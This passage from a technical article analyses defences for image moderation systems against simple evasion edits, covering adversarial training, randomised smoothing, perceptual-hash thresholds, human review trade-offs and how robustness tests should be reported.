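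They trained 240 models for each of three simple tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The models varied in data source, architecture, balance between the two classes and training method. One training method used only clean images. In the other nine, a fifth of the training images were edited copies, and three of these used only ordinary edits such as noise. The team then ran about 130,000 evaluations with 13 kinds of attack.

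They measured the benefit as the relative fall in attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{AMR}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

If training cuts the success rate from 40% to 10%, this mitigation rate is 75%. It is negative if training makes the attack more successful.

The strongest method computed new perturbations throughout training and gradually enlarged them. Its mitigation rate reached up to 96.69% on bikes and motorbikes, and often exceeded 60% against attacks that originally succeeded more than 60% of the time. Training on ordinary edits produced smaller but steadier gains against weak attacks and did poorly against strong ones.

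Adversarial training made attacks more successful in 20.53% of the evaluations, with an average mitigation rate of −35.89%. In absolute terms, the increase was usually smaller than that average suggests, because nearly three-quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time. Their average mitigation rate was −43%, which would raise a 10% success rate to about 14%. For attacks that had succeeded more than 60% of the time, the average loss in the failed cases was under 5%.

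Training backfired more often when the attacker knew less about the target. Attackers who matched the defender's data source, architecture and class balance accounted for 1.61% of these failures, and those who matched none of the three accounted for 28.70%, partly because the second group had about six times as many pairings of models. If each pairing counts equally, training backfired in roughly 8% of the fully matched cases and 24% of the fully mismatched ones. Outsiders who attack a commercial service are usually closer to the second group.

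Marchiori and colleagues' breakdown of the failures by attack lists only the seven computed attacks, so the 20.53% seems to leave out noise, blur and the other ordinary edits.

Eight of the nine methods hardly changed accuracy on clean images, moving the average F1 score by no more than 0.14%. The ninth, which combined two kinds of perturbation, lowered it by 4.26%. Even the small changes could matter for moderation, because most uploads to a platform are harmless, while the test sets had equal numbers of both classes. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would barely change an F1 score measured on such test sets, but it would add 1,000 false flags per million harmless images. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) examines the same question for deepfake detection, a task closer to moderation than telling cats from dogs.

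Training on more labelled images may provide part of the benefit without perturbed copies. PerspectiveVision, the version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues trained on their UnsafeBench images, seemed to withstand optimised perturbations better than the original model. Better labels could also reduce false flags, so this may be the cheapest improvement for a provider that already has the images.

### Guaranteeing a verdict with randomised smoothing

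Filtering and training can be tested only against the edits that somebody tries. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every change below a certain size. The service makes many copies of an upload, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the more common verdict. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that verdict, and p is more than half, no change shorter than

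$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

The formula can be worked out from a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the unsafe side, the image lies 1.28σ from the boundary, since 90% of a bell curve lies on one side of that point. Moving the image 1.28σ toward the boundary splits the copies evenly. For any given p, flipping the verdict takes at least as large a change with a curved boundary as with a flat one.

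With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by a fifth of one brightness level. That gives a PSNR of about 62 dB, and nobody would see the difference. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which only moderately lowered NudeNet's confidence, is 60 times as large. A change of 0.01 to every value, the limit in Qu and colleagues' tests, is 12 times as large.

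Using more copies extends the guarantee only slowly. The service can't know p exactly, so it uses a cautious estimate from its sample. If 100 copies all get the same verdict, it can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375. If the service runs its model on 100,000 copies of one upload and they all agree, the radius rises to 0.95, which still covers only edits that leave the image at about 52 dB or higher.

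Stronger noise would widen the radius, but the model has to recognise harm through that noise. At σ = 0.25, the noisy copies have a PSNR of about 12 dB. NudeNet's average confidence fell to 0.25 at σ = 0.15, so a similar model smoothed without retraining would probably clear many harmful images. The guarantee would apply to those wrong verdicts too, as it would to a false flag on a harmless picture.

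Recent certified results are similar in size. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to hash matching by comparing many noisy copies of an upload and a listed image. They certified a radius of about 0.3 for each of eight hashes and reported that false matches between unrelated images stayed low. The guarantee doesn't cover larger edits such as blur, which they tested separately. They also altered each listed image slightly before publication to strengthen it, but a moderation service can't do that to an uploader's picture.

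### The cost of a wider margin in hash matching

Research on hash matching gives figures for both sides of the trade-off: how much change a match can withstand, and how many harmless images match by mistake. In 2022, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, analysed a hash that shrinks a picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels and describes its broad pattern of light and dark in 64 numbers. The last step is an orthonormal linear transform. It multiplies the picture by a matrix A whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, which can discard part of a change but can't lengthen it:

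$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2=\|A\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

Two images match if their hashes are no more than a threshold T apart, so changing the small grey picture by less than T can't end the match. Doubling T doubles this guaranteed minimum.

To count false matches, Jain and colleagues put 100,000 ImageNet photographs on a list and compared 500,000 others with it. They used the results to estimate how many of 4.5 billion images a day a messaging service would wrongly flag. The table converts those estimates back into rates and gives the guaranteed minimum as a PSNR, where a lower value means that the match withstands a larger change:

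| Threshold T | Smallest change that could end the match | Harmless images matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 dB | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 35 dB | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 29 dB | 4.1% |
| 1.6 | 26 dB | 14.8% |

False matches rise steeply at the end of the range. Going from 0.6 to 1.6 makes the guaranteed minimum less than three times as large but produces about 29 times as many false matches. Even so, this hash had the lowest false-match rate of the five tested, each at its highest threshold. pHash, which turns the same kind of description into 64 bits, had the highest, matching 73.0% of harmless images.

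The rates at the lowest thresholds are probably too high, because Jain and colleagues assumed that no two ImageNet photographs looked alike. With a list of 500,000 images, four quite different hashes all had rates between 0.55% and 0.59%, which suggests that they were matching the same real near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can't explain the steep rise at higher thresholds.

Unrelated photographs often share a layout, which can lead pHash to group them together. *MONET* (2026), a paper on the large image collection of the same name, gives an example in which pHash grouped a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, all small objects on plain backgrounds. pHash also grouped a shoe with a memory card because both were centred on white.

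Such resemblances make it unreliable to choose a threshold by assuming that the bits of two unrelated hashes are independent, which is a common shortcut. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) makes this assumption when it estimates false matches for its own hash. If pHash's 64 bits were independent coin tosses, allowing up to 10 of them to differ would wrongly match 0.1% of uploads against a list of 100,000. Jain and colleagues estimate about 2.4%.

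Newer matching methods face the same trade-off. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, set each method's threshold to allow one false match per ten million comparisons. At that setting, the best method found 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one with a licence that permits commercial use found 65.0%. The limit sounds strict, but every upload has to be compared with the whole list. For a false-match rate q per comparison and a list of N images, the chance of a false match is

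$$1-(1-q)^N$$

if the comparisons are independent. With q at one in ten million and 100,000 listed images, this is about 1%, or 10,000 false matches per million uploads.

### Checking several copies of each upload

A service could also classify an upload in several forms, such as the original, a filtered copy and a greyscale copy, and flag it if any of them looks unsafe. The combined verdict becomes safe only when every copy is safe. If ε*ⱼ is the minimum intensity for copy j alone, and Fⱼ is the share of harmless images flagged through that copy, then

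$$\varepsilon^*_{\text{any}}\ge\max_j\varepsilon^*_j,\qquad \max_j F_j\le F_{\text{any}}\le\sum_j F_j$$

Flagging an image if any copy looks unsafe can't lower the minimum, but it can't reduce the number of false flags either. With four copies and a false-positive rate of 0.5% for each, the combined rate lies between 0.5% and 2%, or 5,000 to 20,000 false flags per million harmless images. The rate stays near 0.5% if all four copies trigger flags on the same harmless images. Requiring a majority of the copies to look unsafe would cause fewer false flags but give less protection.

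Colour inversion is unusually easy to counter because inverting an image twice restores the original. If Amazon's service also checked the negative of each upload, it should catch nearly all of the 423 pornographic images that the service missed in the audit once they were inverted. This would require one extra classification per upload. Before adopting it, Amazon would need to know how often its model flags the negatives of harmless photographs.

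Alecci and colleagues recommend layered checks of this kind but didn't test any. They point out that an uploader can apply a simple edit almost for free, while the platform pays for every repeated check, extra classifier and human review.

### Lowering the threshold and sending doubtful cases to people

An invented example shows what a lower threshold might cost. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 10,000 are harmful, and 500 of the harmful ones have been edited. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 has these effects:

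- The share of harmless images flagged rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.
- The share of unedited harmful images flagged rises from 90% to 93%.
- The share of edited harmful images flagged rises from 60% to 80%.

The platform then catches 385 more harmful images, 100 of them edited, and wrongly flags 9,900 more harmless ones, or about 26 extra false flags for each additional harmful image caught. If only 1,000 of the million uploads were harmful, the ratio would be about 260 to 1.

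The platform could instead keep blocking automatically at 0.5 and have people review the images that score between 0.4 and 0.5. If reviewers judge 95% of these correctly, the results compare as follows:

| | Block at 0.5 | Block at 0.4 | Block at 0.5, review 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless images blocked | 4,950 | 14,850 | 5,445 |
| Harmful images let through | 1,150 | 765 | 784 |
| Images reviewed by people | 0 | 0 | 10,285 |

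Human review keeps nearly all of the gain and avoids 95% of the extra wrongful blocks. At 30 seconds per image, reviewers spend about 86 hours per million uploads, much of it on harmless pictures.

Not every service shows customers which images are doubtful. OpenAI returns its scores, and a Google customer could review the images rated "possible". But Amazon by default returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50, so an image whose only label drops to 45 looks the same as one that was never suspicious.

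Review also misses images whose scores drop from above the band to below it. Heavy noise might lower a score from 0.9 to 0.2, and the image would then pass without anyone seeing it. A separate check for very noisy or blurred uploads could catch some of these. Reviewers would be less accurate on such images, though, because strong blur makes harm harder for people to identify too.

### What a useful robustness report would contain

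To show whether a defence works and what it costs, a tester would need to report:

- the attack success rate at several similarity floors, including strict ones, as exact figures, with PSNR alongside MS-SSIM;
- the minimum intensity in the edit's own units, such as blur radius in pixels, with the range and spacing tested, and with images that never changed kept in the analysis as censored cases;
- the share of images in which people can still identify the harm at the intensity that changed the verdict;
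- the false-positive rate on harmless images, both unedited and edited.

The audit covers part of the first two. It does not include a false-positive rate, because Alecci and colleagues edited only images that a service had already flagged.

Services or versions of a model should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, a provider could lower its threshold, report that fewer attacks succeed and leave out the additional false flags. Kazempourradi and colleagues provide a good procedure for hashes. They set each threshold on one half of the unrelated images and measured errors on the other half, so that no method benefited from a threshold fitted to its own test.

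Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many images. A test with no false flags among 1,000 harmless images is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags per million harmless images. A tester needs about 19,000 harmless images to measure a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points.

The test images have to be different pictures, because edited copies of the same picture tend to succeed or fail together. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the number of originals for this reason. A tester who makes 19 copies of each of 1,000 photographs has 19,000 results, but may have little more evidence than 1,000 separate photographs would give.
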